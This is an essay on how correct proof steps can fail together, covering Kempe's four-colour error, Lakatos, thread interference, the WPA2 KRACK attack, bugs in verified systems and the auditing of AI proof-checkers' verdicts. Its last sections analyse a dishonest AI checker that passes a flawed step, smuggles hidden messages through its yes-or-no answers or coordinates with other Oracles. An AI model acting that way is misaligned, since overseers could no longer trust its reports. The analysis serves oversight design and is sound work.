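Two steps can each be correct and still fail together if the first destroys something the second needs. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if regions that share a border must have different colours. The proof was accepted for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found that it had this flaw.

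Kempe's proof colours a map one region at a time. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe shrinks that region to a point, colours the smaller map, and puts the region back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. If four neighbours use all four colours, Kempe's argument for freeing one is correct. The difficult case is five neighbours with four colours. Suppose the neighbours are numbered 1 to 5 in order around the uncoloured region, with 1 and 3 blue, 2 red, 4 green and 5 yellow.

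Kempe's tool is now called a Kempe chain. A red-green chain, for example, consists of a red region and every region reachable from it by crossing only red and green regions. Exchanging red and green throughout the chain keeps the map correctly coloured, because no region bordering the chain is red or green.

If the red–green chain from region 2 doesn't reach region 4, swapping its colours turns region 2 green and frees red. If the red–yellow chain from region 2 doesn't reach region 5, swapping its colours also frees red. That leaves only the case where the first chain reaches region 4 and the second reaches region 5.

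Each chain then forms a closed ring with the uncoloured region. The red–yellow ring separates region 1 from region 4, so region 1's blue–green chain can't reach region 4. Exchanging blue and green in that chain turns region 1 green and leaves the other four neighbours alone. Likewise, the red–green ring separates region 3 from region 5, so a blue–yellow exchange turns region 3 yellow and leaves the others alone. Kempe did both:

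| Neighbour | At the start | First exchange only | Second exchange only | Kempe's result for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | Green | Blue | Green |
| 2 | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| 3 | Blue | Blue | Yellow | Yellow |
| 4 | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| 5 | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

The last column contains no blue, so the uncoloured region can be blue.

The third and fourth columns are correct, but the last one need not be. Both rings contain red regions, so they can cross at one. Part of the red–green ring may then lie on region 1's side of the red–yellow ring, where the first exchange can turn a green region of the red–green ring blue and leave a gap in that ring. If region 3's blue–yellow chain now runs through the gap to region 5, the second exchange turns region 5 blue. The neighbours are then green, red, yellow, green and blue, so no colour is free. Doing the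 exchanges in the opposite order can fail in the same way. Heawood drew a map of 25 regions on which Kempe's method fails.

Kempe had shown that a ring separates regions 3 and 5 in the original colouring, but he relied on that ring after changing the colouring. A checker can find the flaw by asking, "After the first exchange, does a red–green ring still separate region 3 from region 5?" The engineer's database plan failed similarly when the restart undid the freeze on names. Her plan did list the freeze as a condition of the later step, though, while Kempe's proof never mentioned that the ring had to survive.

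### Lakatos's hidden lemmas

Heawood's map refutes Kempe's proof but not the theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a counterexample to a lemma "local" and a counterexample to the theorem "global". He drew the distinction in *Proofs and Refutations*, a classroom dialogue first published in 1963 and 1964, about the formula

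V − E + F = 2

for the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid. For a cube, it gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

In a proof that also goes back to Cauchy, the teacher in the dialogue removes one face and stretches the rest flat, so V − E + F should now be 1. The teacher then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. Finally, the teacher removes the triangles one at a time, again without changing the total, until a single triangle remains, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

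A student objects that removing a triangle from the middle takes away a face but no edges or vertices, which changes the total. This counterexample is local but not global, because the lemma about removing triangles is false as stated but the cube still satisfies the formula. The proof can be repaired by choosing a suitable order and removing triangles from the outside.

A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it is a counterexample of both kinds. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 4 instead of 2, and the rest of the surface can't be stretched flat after one face is removed.

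The cylinder is the most instructive case for anyone writing local questions. If curved faces and edges count, it has no corners, two edges and three faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 1, not the 2 that the theorem requires. Yet every lemma seems to hold. Without its top, the cylinder can be flattened into a disc inside a ring. The lemma that each diagonal adds one edge and one face also holds, but only because a cylinder has no corners and so no diagonals. Lakatos concluded that a counterexample to the theorem that contradicts none of the stated lemmas points to a hidden lemma, which the proof uses without stating. Here the hidden lemma is that diagonals can cut every face into triangles.

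The guarantee leads to the same conclusion, because the four conditions can't all hold if the theorem has a counterexample. So if the correct answer to every local question is yes, a question must be missing. Running the proof on the counterexample, as with the horses Ada and Bess, may then show where. The line "every face is now a triangle" is false of the cylinder, and the earlier lines about diagonals don't imply it. Lakatos analysed Cauchy's theorem about infinite sums in the same way. Its hidden lemma, which Philipp Seidel found in 1847, is that the same number of terms must work for every x.

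### Threads that interfere

Programs often consist of threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and may change the same data. Suppose x is 0, one thread adds 1 to it, and another adds 2. Each thread meets its contract when it runs alone:

{x = 0} x = x + 1 {x = 1} and {x = 0} x = x + 2 {x = 2}.

If correct threads could simply be joined, x would end up as both 1 and 2.

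Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, allow two threads to be joined only if their proofs are "interference-free". Each proof records statements that must be true at certain points in its thread, such as "x = 0" before the addition. The added check is that no assignment in the other thread can make any of these statements false. In symbols, let A be a statement in one thread's proof, and let T be an assignment in the other thread with precondition P. Then

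{A and P} T {A}

must be true.

The two proofs above fail this check, since adding 2 makes "x = 0" false. Owicki and Gries repair them by weakening the statements to allow for what the other thread may already have done:

| Thread | Before its addition | After its addition |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | x is 0 or 2 | x is 1 or 3 |
| Adds 2 | x is 0 or 1 | x is 2 or 3 |

Each addition might make either of the other thread's two statements false, so there are four extra questions. One question is "x is 0 or 2, and x is also 0 or 1. A program adds 2 to x. Must x be 0 or 2?" The answer is yes, because x must start at 0 and so becomes 2. The other three answers are also yes. When both threads have finished, x is 1 or 3 and also 2 or 3, so it is 3.

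This assumes that each addition happens as a single step. If the computer reads x and writes the result back separately, both threads can read 0, and x ends up as 1 or 2 depending on which thread writes last. The proof applies to programs where nothing can happen between the read and the write, so somebody must confirm that the real program works this way.

Owicki and Gries point out that people usually look for interference by imagining the orders in which two threads might run, and can easily miss one. Two threads with ten instructions each can run in 184,756 different orders. If each thread's proof has ten statements, there are only 200 pairs to check, each made up of a statement and an instruction from the other thread.

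Most of those pairs are trivial, because the instruction changes nothing that the statement mentions. In another of their examples, two threads look for the first positive number in a list, one in the even positions and the other in the odd ones. Each shares the position of the first positive number it has found. Only one kind of assignment in each thread affects a statement in the other's proof, and checking it takes a line or two. A thread's search is complete once it has reached or passed the earlier of the two shared positions. The other thread can only make that position earlier, so a completed search stays complete.

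However, the statements about one thread now depend on what the other does. With ordinary contracts, a programmer can rewrite a function without rechecking its callers, but here they have to check a new assignment in one thread against the whole proof of the other. Lamport comments in a note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that the method doesn't allow a clean division of a proof into levels. He regards it as a way of organising the proof of a single invariant for the whole program.

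### The Wi-Fi standard with two proofs

A Wi-Fi network using WPA2 protects its traffic in two stages. First, the device and the router exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a new key. The device then encrypts each packet using the key and a packet number, which starts at zero and increases by one with each packet.

Researchers had proved both the handshake and the encryption secure. A 2005 proof shows that attackers cannot learn the key from the handshake, even if they tamper with the messages. Other proofs show that the encryption is secure as long as no packet number is used twice with the same key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) notes that, apart from password guessing, nobody found an attack on the handshake for over a decade.

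Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found such an error in 2017 in the four-message handshake of WPA2, a Wi-Fi security protocol. The device installs the key when the third message arrives, and replies with the fourth. If an attacker blocks that reply, the router sends the third message again. The device then installs the same key again, which resets the packet number to zero.

The encryption combines each packet with a string of bits that depends only on the key and the packet number, flipping a bit of the packet wherever the string has a 1. Suppose the string 0110 is used for two packets, turning 1010 into 1100 and 0011 into 0101. An attacker who sees both encrypted packets and guesses that the first was 1010 can compare 1010 with 1100 to work out the string, then use it to decrypt the second packet. Such a guess is realistic because real packets often have predictable contents.

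Both proofs were correct. The attack doesn't reveal the key, and the encryption is secure as long as packet numbers don't repeat. But nobody had shown that they don't, and condition 2 failed because the second proof's premise didn't hold where WPA2 relied on it. The proofs left open whether a device could install the same key twice. Vanhoef found the problem when he reread some code that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

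Some devices contained a second composition error. It is sensible to erase a key from memory once it has been installed, and to install whatever key is in memory when the third message arrives. Phones running Android 6 did both, so when the third message was repeated, they installed an all-zero key, which made decryption trivial.

### Bugs around verified programs

Machine-checked proofs can have the same weakness where they meet the outside world. A distributed system is a group of servers that work together, for example by keeping copies of the same data. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved them correct with mechanical verifiers. They still found 16 bugs:

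| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code or assumptions linking the verified part to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A server erased its old saved state before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once |
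| The protocols, which govern how the servers agree | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for over eight months and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. They found none, although established systems without such proofs have many. The linking code was much simpler, often only a few hundred lines, but it had 11 bugs, nine of which made servers crash or stop responding.

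Many of these bugs came from relying on an outside service for more than it guarantees. Verdi's server was written as if one network read would always return a whole request, but a read may return only part of one. Chapar's algorithm requires a reliable network, but its developers ran it over one that can lose or duplicate messages, so an old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one. These bugs are failures of condition 2, like the lemma whose statement was stronger when it was used than when it was proved.

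One crash came from code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified function. The function calls itself once for each request that a recovering server has missed. When that server had missed more than 500,000 requests, another server ran out of the memory set aside for such calls. The proof didn't include that memory limit, just as Bentley's proof of binary search didn't include the maximum size of an integer.

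The two faulty specifications show how condition 4 can fail. IronFleet ignored repeated requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues turned this protection off by changing seven lines of the program, and the verifier still accepted it. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include the property. In effect, the two groups disagreed about what the theorem should state.

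The other specification bug was in a test for a photo-sharing program. The test should have confirmed that if a user can see the announcement of a new photo, the photo is there too. Instead, it checked again for the announcement, which the program had just found. The correct answer to the local question was therefore yes, whether or not the photo was missing.

The three bugs in the tools differ from the others because a faulty tool can give a wrong verdict. The study is also small, and the systems were research prototypes. But IronFleet had the least unverified code and no bugs in its linking code, so verifying more of the connections seems to help.

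### Could anyone have listed all the questions?

After a composition error is found, someone can usually name the question that would have exposed it. For proofs, the guarantee supports the view that every such error comes from a question nobody asked. It requires one question for each step, one for each citation, a search for loops, and a comparison with the theorem. If every claim is fully stated, this list covers everything that needs checking.

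The opposing view is that nobody can write the list in advance. The cryptographer Matthew Green gives reasons for this view in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). He thinks nobody examined the two halves of WPA2 together because this is very hard. The number of cases to consider grows exponentially, and every added component makes the problem worse. The standard also had no precise description of the handshake's possible states, so programmers had to piece one together from scattered pseudocode.

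A reader replied under Green's post that combining the two proofs isn't hard and involves no exponential growth. The reader thought researchers could easily have produced a combined proof if the standards body had demanded one, and would have found the bug. Later work gives this view some support. A formal model that covers both halves of WPA2 exhibits the attack unless it includes the repairs, though the people who built the model already knew what to look for.

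The disagreement depends largely on whether the claims are fully stated. "Secure as long as no packet number repeats" was an explicit premise, and a list of citations with their premises would have led to the right question in 2005. The limit on memory was not a premise in anyone's proof, so no such list would have included it. Unstated premises are less of a problem in mathematics than in software, because definitions settle what a proof is about, while a program also depends on networks, disks and people. But a proof in ordinary prose can have them too, as the cylinder example shows. The view that someone forgot to ask a question is more convincing for errors in how stated claims fit together than for assumptions nobody had thought to state.

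One might try to make up for this by asking whether every two claims are compatible. Among n claims, there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs, which is 44,850 for a proof with 300 claims. A decision model that takes 0.11 seconds per answer would need about 82 minutes. The larger cost is in false alarms, since a rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 45 of them. And pairs aren't enough. The claims "x < y", "y < z" and "z < x" can't all be true, although any two of them can. Asking about every group of three would take another 4,455,100 questions.

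Errors are also more likely in some pairs than in others. In a proof, the 900 citations are better places to look. For threads or the steps of a plan, the pairs worth checking are those in which one piece can change something the other relies on. Kempe's two exchanges are such a pair, because both can recolour the same regions.

Breaking the text on purpose can reveal questions that nobody has thought of. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables parts of a program and reruns the verifier. If the verifier still accepts the program, either the disabled part was unnecessary or the specification doesn't require what it did. The same test works for a proof. Replacing 2 with 4 in the proof that √2 is irrational makes the theorem false, so at least one of the six answers must change from yes to no, and the answer about the lemma does. If all six had stayed yes, the decomposition would have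 been incomplete. Replacing 2 with 3 doesn't test the decomposition, because √3 is also irrational and the same proof works for it.

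## Can a person audit the verdicts?

If an author receives 500 local verdicts but has to check the whole proof again before she can believe them, she has saved no work. In an audit, a person tries to find out how far she can rely on the verdicts, and does so with less work than checking the text would take.

A person auditing the verdicts has three things to examine. Any single verdict may be wrong. The list of questions may leave something out or misstate what the author wrote. The statement at the top, which is the theorem the AI checked, may not be the theorem the author wants to claim.

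Verdicts on small claims are easier for a person to audit than a verdict on a whole proof. Suppose the checker accepts the claim that if 4 divides n², then 4 divides n. An auditor can test this without reading the rest of the proof. She can try n = 2, see that the verdict is wrong, and point to the line it concerns. If the checker had only judged a 60-page proof correct as a whole, she would have to read all 60 pages to test that verdict, and if she disagreed, the dispute would still cover the whole proof.

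In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) observed this advantage among students whose proofs a computer checked step by step. One student, who sometimes disagreed with the computer, wasn't always sure of the whole proof but found that "it's much easier to decide if one step is correct".

A "no" is usually easier to recheck than a "yes". A checker can support a no with a counterexample, which takes seconds to confirm, but if it gives a yes without an explanation, the auditor has to work out the reasoning herself. If auditing a verdict takes five minutes on average, 500 verdicts take about 42 hours and 50 take about four. Steps that rely on specialist theorems could take much longer.

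### Rechecking 50 verdicts out of 500

Suppose the auditor picks 50 of the 500 verdicts at random. If exactly one of the 500 is wrong, she has a 50/500 = 10 percent chance of picking it. If w verdicts are wrong, the chance that she picks none of them is

(450/500) × (449/499) × (448/498) × …,

with w factors. The table shows how often she finds at least one wrong verdict, assuming that she recognises it when she sees it.

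| Wrong verdicts among the 500 | 50 rechecked | 200 rechecked | 475 rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 95% |
| 5 | 41% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 25 | 93% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

So a sample of 50 can expose a careless checker but will probably miss a single mistake. If she finds nothing wrong, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 28 of the 500 verdicts are wrong, because if 28 or more were wrong, at least 95 percent of such samples would include one. This is useful evidence about the checker, but one wrong verdict can be enough to leave the theorem unproved. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single wrong verdict, she would have to recheck 475 of the 500.

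Finding a wrong verdict is more informative than finding none. One wrong verdict in a sample of 50 suggests about ten in the full list, and the author should then stop relying on the verdicts outside the sample.

Sampling also can't establish the tiny error rates, such as 0.01 percent per step, that a useful bound on the whole proof requires. If k random rechecks find no mistakes, the auditor can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 3/k. Showing that it is below 0.01 percent therefore takes about 30,000 clean rechecks, far more than one proof can provide. The auditor could collect them over many proofs, but the result would apply to a new proof only if that proof resembled the old ones.

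### Choosing which verdicts to recheck

The dependency graph lets the auditor do better than a random sample of all 500 claims. If the main theorem relies on 300 of them, she can ignore the other 200. If one of those 300 verdicts is wrong and she checks 50 of them at random, her chance of finding it is 50/300, or about 17 percent.

She can also start with the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Suppose repeated runs of the checker disagreed about 60 of the 300 claims, and the one wrong verdict has a 50 percent chance of being among them. If she rechecks 50 of those 60, she has about a 42 percent chance of finding it.

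The number of claims that rest on a lemma measures how much of the paper a flaw in it could undermine. A lemma that supports one claim can matter as much to the truth of the main theorem as a lemma that supports 200. But an author who wants to know how much of her paper would hold up should recheck the heavily used lemmas first.

A sample of verdicts chosen for importance doesn't measure the checker's general error rate. The auditor could choose 25 verdicts for importance and 25 at random, but finding no errors in the random ones wouldn't rule out an error rate of 10 percent.

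To audit the list of questions, a person should sample sentences from the paper instead of verdicts. She can pick 50 at random and look for the question that covers each one. This may expose sentences that the decomposition skipped and mistakes that the AI fixed when it rewrote the text. It won't expose a step that the author left out, such as a missing case.

### How mathematicians read proofs

Someone who rechecks 50 separate verdicts may never understand the argument. How much this matters depends on how experts normally check a proof.

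Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine research mathematicians and identified three strategies for reading proofs. The mathematicians sometimes relied on colleagues who had read the proof, sometimes read it line by line, and sometimes divided it into large modules and asked whether these fitted together to prove the theorem. Only line-by-line reading resembles answering local questions.

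In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock recorded readers' eye movements because people can be wrong about how they read. Twelve mathematicians and 18 first-year students judged whether six short proofs were valid. A reader who skims a proof first should reach the last line early. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, and the students about two-thirds of the way through.

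The mathematicians moved between lines about 50 percent more often than the students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the longest proof, they went back to the previous line especially often where a step needed a reason that the proof didn't state. This looks a lot like checking whether one line follows from another.

The longest proof falsely claimed that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected the proof, but only 55 percent of the students did, so an auditor needs some skill even for short questions.

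Researchers still dispute whether mathematicians skim a proof first. Weber and Mejia-Ramos argued that they often do, in a reanalysis of the same data published by NCTM (2013), the American association of mathematics teachers. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, then tracked experts' eyes as they read full research papers and again found no skimming. The purpose of reading may not matter much. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between people told to check a proof and people told to understand it.

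Eye movements show where people look, but not what they are thinking about. A mathematician could be considering the whole structure of a proof while she stares at line 5. She also has the rest of the proof in front of her, whereas an auditor has only a list of isolated questions.

Mathematics educators distinguish between local comprehension of a proof, such as knowing why each step follows, and holistic comprehension, such as knowing the main idea or how the proof works out in an example. Local comprehension is enough to recheck verdicts, but holistic comprehension is more useful for auditing the list of questions, because someone who knows how an argument is supposed to work is more likely to notice a missing part. So it seems sensible to read the author's overview and the top level of the dependency graph before sampling any verdicts.

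### When the auditor disagrees

The mathematicians in the eye-movement study disagreed. One proof, which used logarithms and the number e, split them six to six. One mathematician objected that the proof left out its definition of the exponential function. Another thought it was probably valid but had many hidden assumptions. Five of the 12 rejected a different proof that earlier researchers had presented as a model of a correct one.

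Inglis and Alcock suggest that some of these disagreements came from different standards, although some readers may have spotted problems that others missed. An auditor who overrules a verdict may therefore have found a mistake, or may expect more detail than the checker does. As a test, two people could recheck the same sample independently. If they disagree with each other as often as with the AI, their objections are weak evidence against it.

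### Do people notice when the computer is wrong?

A person auditing five hundred verdicts, nearly all of them yes, may also start approving them without checking. A mathematician who accepts a proof because colleagues have read it might likewise accept the verdicts because an AI has checked the claims.

The LeanSide study offers some evidence about this, although its verdicts come from the theorem prover Lean, not from an AI's judgement. A language model translates each step of a student's proof into Lean and looks for a Lean proof of it. The system then translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language and shows it beside the student's sentence, marked green if Lean accepted a proof of it. A wrong step can hardly turn green unless the translation changed its meaning. The students therefore had to watch for altered steps and for correct steps that the system had failed to prove.

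In 23 sessions, students taking a linear algebra course produced 137 proofs. Experts judged that the system had altered 18 of the 1,038 correct steps and 22 of the 117 wrong ones. Alterations were about 11 times as common among the wrong steps, where they do the most harm. In 12 cases, the student had made a slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean can't express such a product, so the language model kept adjusting the statement until Lean accepted it, which repaired the student's mistake.

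The students correctly identified 83 percent of the altered steps and 87 percent of the faithful ones. If these rates held for all 1,155 steps, students would rightly object to about 33 translations and wrongly object to about 145. An unfounded objection only means checking the translation again, but people may stop objecting if their objections are usually wrong.

Students were much better at recognising false alarms. When the system rejected a correct step, they agreed with the experts 99 percent of the time that the rejection was a mistake. They paid less attention to green steps because they dealt with the error messages first. In three cases, a student overlooked an altered step and then wasted effort on revisions. Before handing in their work, students had to confirm that each translation was what they had meant, but they usually left this until every step was green.

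Doubtful students did not immediately become more confident when the whole proof was marked as verified. Their confidence grew as they compared the translated steps with their own, which suggests that the verdicts on individual steps persuaded them more than the overall verdict.

These conditions made auditing easier. The students were checking their own proofs, so they knew what every sentence was supposed to mean, and a researcher asked them about each translation. Someone going through 500 verdicts on another person's paper would probably notice less. Asking the AI to explain its answers may not help, since Guo and colleagues cite research in which fluent explanations made wrong conclusions harder to reject.

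You can measure rubber-stamping by slipping ten deliberately wrong verdicts into the auditor's sample and telling her that some are there. If she catches seven, she probably misses about 30 percent of the real mistakes. Her chance of finding a single wrong verdict with a random sample of 50 then falls from 10 to 7 percent.

### Verdicts that a program can recheck

If every step has a formal version, a theorem prover can recheck all 500, so sampling is unnecessary. Three systems try to produce these formal versions from ordinary proofs.

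*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate a proof, one sentence at a time, into the language of Isabelle, another theorem prover. A sentence that passes Isabelle's check stays in the record. If a sentence fails, the model can try again, or the user can put it on hold, and the system then assumes it is true and continues. The sentences on hold are exactly the ones an auditor still has to check.

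Hu and colleagues tested StepProof on correct solutions to primary-school problems, using a small model. With a single attempt, 6.1 percent of the solutions passed completely, compared with 5.3 percent when the model translated each solution as a whole. With up to ten retries for each failed step, StepProof's figure rose to 27.9 percent. But they don't report how many of the accepted translations matched the original sentences. Retrying makes this more worrying, because each attempt is another chance to produce a statement that passes only because it is easier to prove than the original sentence.

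*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) follows the author's argument more closely. Its system first has a language model draw the dependency graph. It then turns each claim into a separate Lean lemma and looks for a proof that uses only the claims cited in the original. Without this restriction, the prover took shortcuts. In one proof, the author had derived the third step from the second, but the prover derived it from the first and left the second unused. The resulting proof was valid but did not check the author's reasoning.

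If ProofFlow can't prove a lemma, it tries to prove the negation. A proof of the negation shows that the lemma is false as translated, which gives the auditor a definite result to examine. If both attempts fail, the lemma remains undecided.

Cabral and colleagues score each step from 0 to 1 for how well the translation matches the original. A step gets 0 if Lean rejects it or if it relies on the wrong claims. On 184 undergraduate-level theorems, ProofFlow averaged 0.545, translating whole proofs averaged 0.123, and a sentence-by-sentence method like StepProof averaged 0.072.

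These scores exaggerate ProofFlow's lead. A whole-proof translation scores 0 if it has a single error, while ProofFlow still gets credit for its other steps. ProofFlow also used models trained specially for Lean. A fairer measure is how often Lean accepted every part of a proof, which was 37.5 percent of the time for ProofFlow and 14.1 percent for whole-proof translation.

About 39 percent of ProofFlow's steps failed at the translation stage, mostly because the translation changed the meaning. Only about 6 percent failed because the system could neither prove nor disprove an acceptable translation. The main difficulty is therefore translating each step faithfully. A language model judged whether the translations were faithful, so its judgments also need an audit.

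Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoid an AI judge in *LeanTutor*. They work with simple proofs about natural numbers for which people have written a Lean version. A translated step counts as faithful if it is identical to the human version or leaves the same things to be proved. Their step-by-step method, using GPT-4o mini (a small model from 2024) and a sample Lean proof of each theorem as a guide, translated 56.8 percent of steps faithfully, but only 18 percent of the correct proofs were faithful from beginning to end.

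Translating whole proofs at once did somewhat better on the correct proofs, at 26.7 percent, but worse on the incorrect ones. Lean accepted 50 of the 150 whole-proof translations, but only about 40 counted as faithful, so roughly ten or more of the accepted proofs departed from the original. Some of these may have been harmless variations, because the faithfulness test is strict. The test also requires a human translation for comparison, which someone writing a new proof doesn't have.

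Mehta, Lu and colleagues measure omissions and additions separately in *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*. In 100 student proofs, 72 percent of the students' steps had a matching Lean lemma. Of the lemmas, 79 percent matched something the student had written, and the rest were additions. A language model again decided what matched. Some of the unmatched steps may have been definitions, which don't need their own lemma.

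A step can also be faithful and verified without supporting the author's reasoning. One student using LeanSide learned that Lean had accepted a step only because both sides of an equation were 0, which wasn't the student's reason. Another user learned that the prover had used the proof's final conclusion to justify an earlier step. Both found this out from comments in the Lean code, which researchers had invited them to read. Most of the other users said the code contained nothing they needed.

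### What the formal statement says

Once Lean has accepted a complete proof, the auditor no longer needs to sample verdicts or look for missing questions, because Lean has checked every step and citation and doesn't allow circular arguments. She should confirm that the proof contains no placeholders or extra assumptions, which Lean can list for her. She also has to decide whether the formal statement matches what the author meant.

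Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read its formal statement and the definitions it uses, and skip the lemmas, because a mistranslated lemma can't make Lean accept a false theorem. But if the author wants to know whether her own proof works, somebody has to compare every lemma with her text.

Mathematicians who formalise a long proof often begin with a blueprint, a document that splits the proof into definitions and lemmas in ordinary language and links each one to its Lean version. Software draws the dependency graph and colours it to show which lemmas have a formal statement and which have a finished proof. People who understand the argument decide how to split it, and a volunteer can then prove one lemma without understanding the rest.

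Terence Tao organised a project of this kind for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which he had just proved with Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners. The volunteers finished the Lean proof in about three weeks in late 2023.

The theorem is about strings of n bits, which we add bit by bit without carrying. A subgroup is a set of these strings that contains the sum of any two of its members. If a set A has at most K times as many different sums of two members as it has members, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subgroup H cover A, and H is no larger than A.

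An auditor can read this statement in a minute, but she has to read all of it. If a translator left out the condition that H is no larger than A, H could be the set of all strings, and one copy of H would cover any A. Lean would accept a proof of this version because it is true, and nothing in the lemmas would show that the theorem had become trivial.

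## When the checker itself may be untrustworthy

So far, every wrong verdict has been an accident in which the checker overlooked a condition, misread a convention or never saw a definition. People who worry about Oracles worry that an AI might choose its answers to serve some aim of its own. Such a checker might pass a proof it knows is wrong, or use its answers to influence readers. Splitting a proof makes false verdicts easier to catch, but also gives the checker many more answers with which to influence readers.

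### How much the answers can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. For a proof with 1,000 steps, an overall verdict therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a bisection carries about 10. Separate verdicts on every step carry up to 1,000 bits, enough for a text message of 125 characters.

Some precautions against accidents raise these totals. Asking every question three times raises the 1,000 bits to 3,000. Letting the checker answer "can't tell" raises the 1,000 bits to about 1,585, because a choice among three answers carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

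These figures are upper limits. The author has already written the proof, so only one list of verdicts is correct, and a checker can choose what to send only by giving wrong answers. About 2.7 × 10²³ different lists contain at most ten wrong answers, so a checker that gives up to ten can send up to 78 bits. It can send less if people are better at catching wrong answers.

It is hard to say how many bits a harmful message needs. But even ten bits give a dishonest checker some influence, since it can steer a bisection to any line. An author who doesn't check that line herself may spend a week rewriting work that was correct.

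### Answers that are safe one at a time

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of how answers that are safe individually can be dangerous when combined. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is harmless, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If nobody can tell whether the first half is right until the second half arrives, each Oracle can supply half of a harmful message, and both gain if it works. A single Oracle whose reward depends on several answers poses the same risk.

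Their remedy is for the designers to find out whether each answer was right, reward the Oracle and shut it down before asking the next question. The Oracle therefore does not benefit from whatever later answers might add to its own.

This requires a way to settle each answer separately, which is possible much more often for local questions than for global ones. A counterexample can confirm that the checker was right to reject a claim, and a person or an algebra program can redo a line of algebra that the checker accepted. It may take years to find out whether a checker was right to accept a whole 60-page proof, as it did with the referees' approval of the 2004 *Annals of Mathematics* paper.

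Bisection doesn't suit the remedy well. Its early questions, such as "Is everything up to line 500 correct?", are hard to settle until later answers have led the search to a flaw, as in the example with two Oracles. The exception is a search that runs the proof on a counterexample, because a calculation may settle each answer immediately.

Even with local questions, settling all 1,000 answers would defeat the purpose of using an Oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke have another design that needs far fewer settled answers. Their counterfactual Oracle can earn a reward only when a random event hides its answer from everybody and an automatic system judges the answer instead. If people will read the answer, the reward is zero regardless of its content. The Oracle therefore can't gain by influencing its readers, and its best policy is to answer as if nobody will read the answer.

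For a proof, the random event might hide 20 of the 1,000 answers, and a theorem prover could check those 20. But some steps are too hard to translate into the prover's formal language. If the Oracle can recognise these steps, it has no incentive to answer them correctly.

Mathematics suits both designs in one respect, because a verdict on a lemma doesn't affect whether the lemma is true. Armstrong and O'Rourke prefer questions whose answers don't depend on whether anyone hears them. By contrast, in their simulation of company profits, a company that would have made a profit of 6 makes 7.8 if the Oracle publicly predicts 6, because investors and customers react.

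Both designs also assume that the system cares only about the reward for its current answer. Nobody can confirm that by reading the verdicts.

### One bit, or something to audit

An ordinary program can ask the AI all 1,000 local questions inside a closed machine, combine the verdicts and release a single pass or fail. This keeps the channel as narrow as possible while still asking small questions. But the author can't recheck any of the verdicts, and if the proof fails, she doesn't know where. She has several alternatives:

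| What leaves the machine | Most it can carry | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| One combined verdict | 1 bit | Nothing, unless she checks the proof herself |
| 50 verdicts picked at random | 50 bits | Whether the checker is often wrong |
| The first ten failures, or all of them if there are fewer | 78 bits | Every objection listed, and usually every yes |
| All verdicts | 1,000 bits | Every verdict |

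The program must pick the random sample after the checker has answered everything. Otherwise, the checker could take care over those 50 questions alone.

Releasing only the failures also reveals the passes, since any step missing from a complete list of failures must have passed. The list therefore carries the same 1,000 bits as all the verdicts. Stopping after ten failures limits the list to 78 bits. If it has fewer than ten entries, the author still knows every verdict and can recheck whichever she likes. Since a good checker rejects few steps of a nearly correct proof, stopping at ten seems the best compromise for most authors.

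How much the checker should be allowed to output also depends on what the author is worried about. Limiting its answer to a single bit is the best protection against a hidden message, but the checker can still use that bit to approve a false theorem.

A single false yes from the checker can let a flawed proof pass. A dishonest checker can place that error on the flawed step, while an accidental error could fall on any step. If the checker answered 999 questions correctly and lied about the one flawed step, it would be right 99.9 percent of the time, and a random recheck of 50 of its 1,000 verdicts would miss the lie 95 percent of the time. Error rates measured on other proofs are weak evidence of how reliable such a checker is, and asking it the same question again is useless.

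### Results that survive a few wrong answers

Some long chains of questions are less fragile. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 customer reviews and reports that most are favourable, and in fact 6,000 are. A few dozen wrong answers about individual reviews wouldn't change that conclusion.

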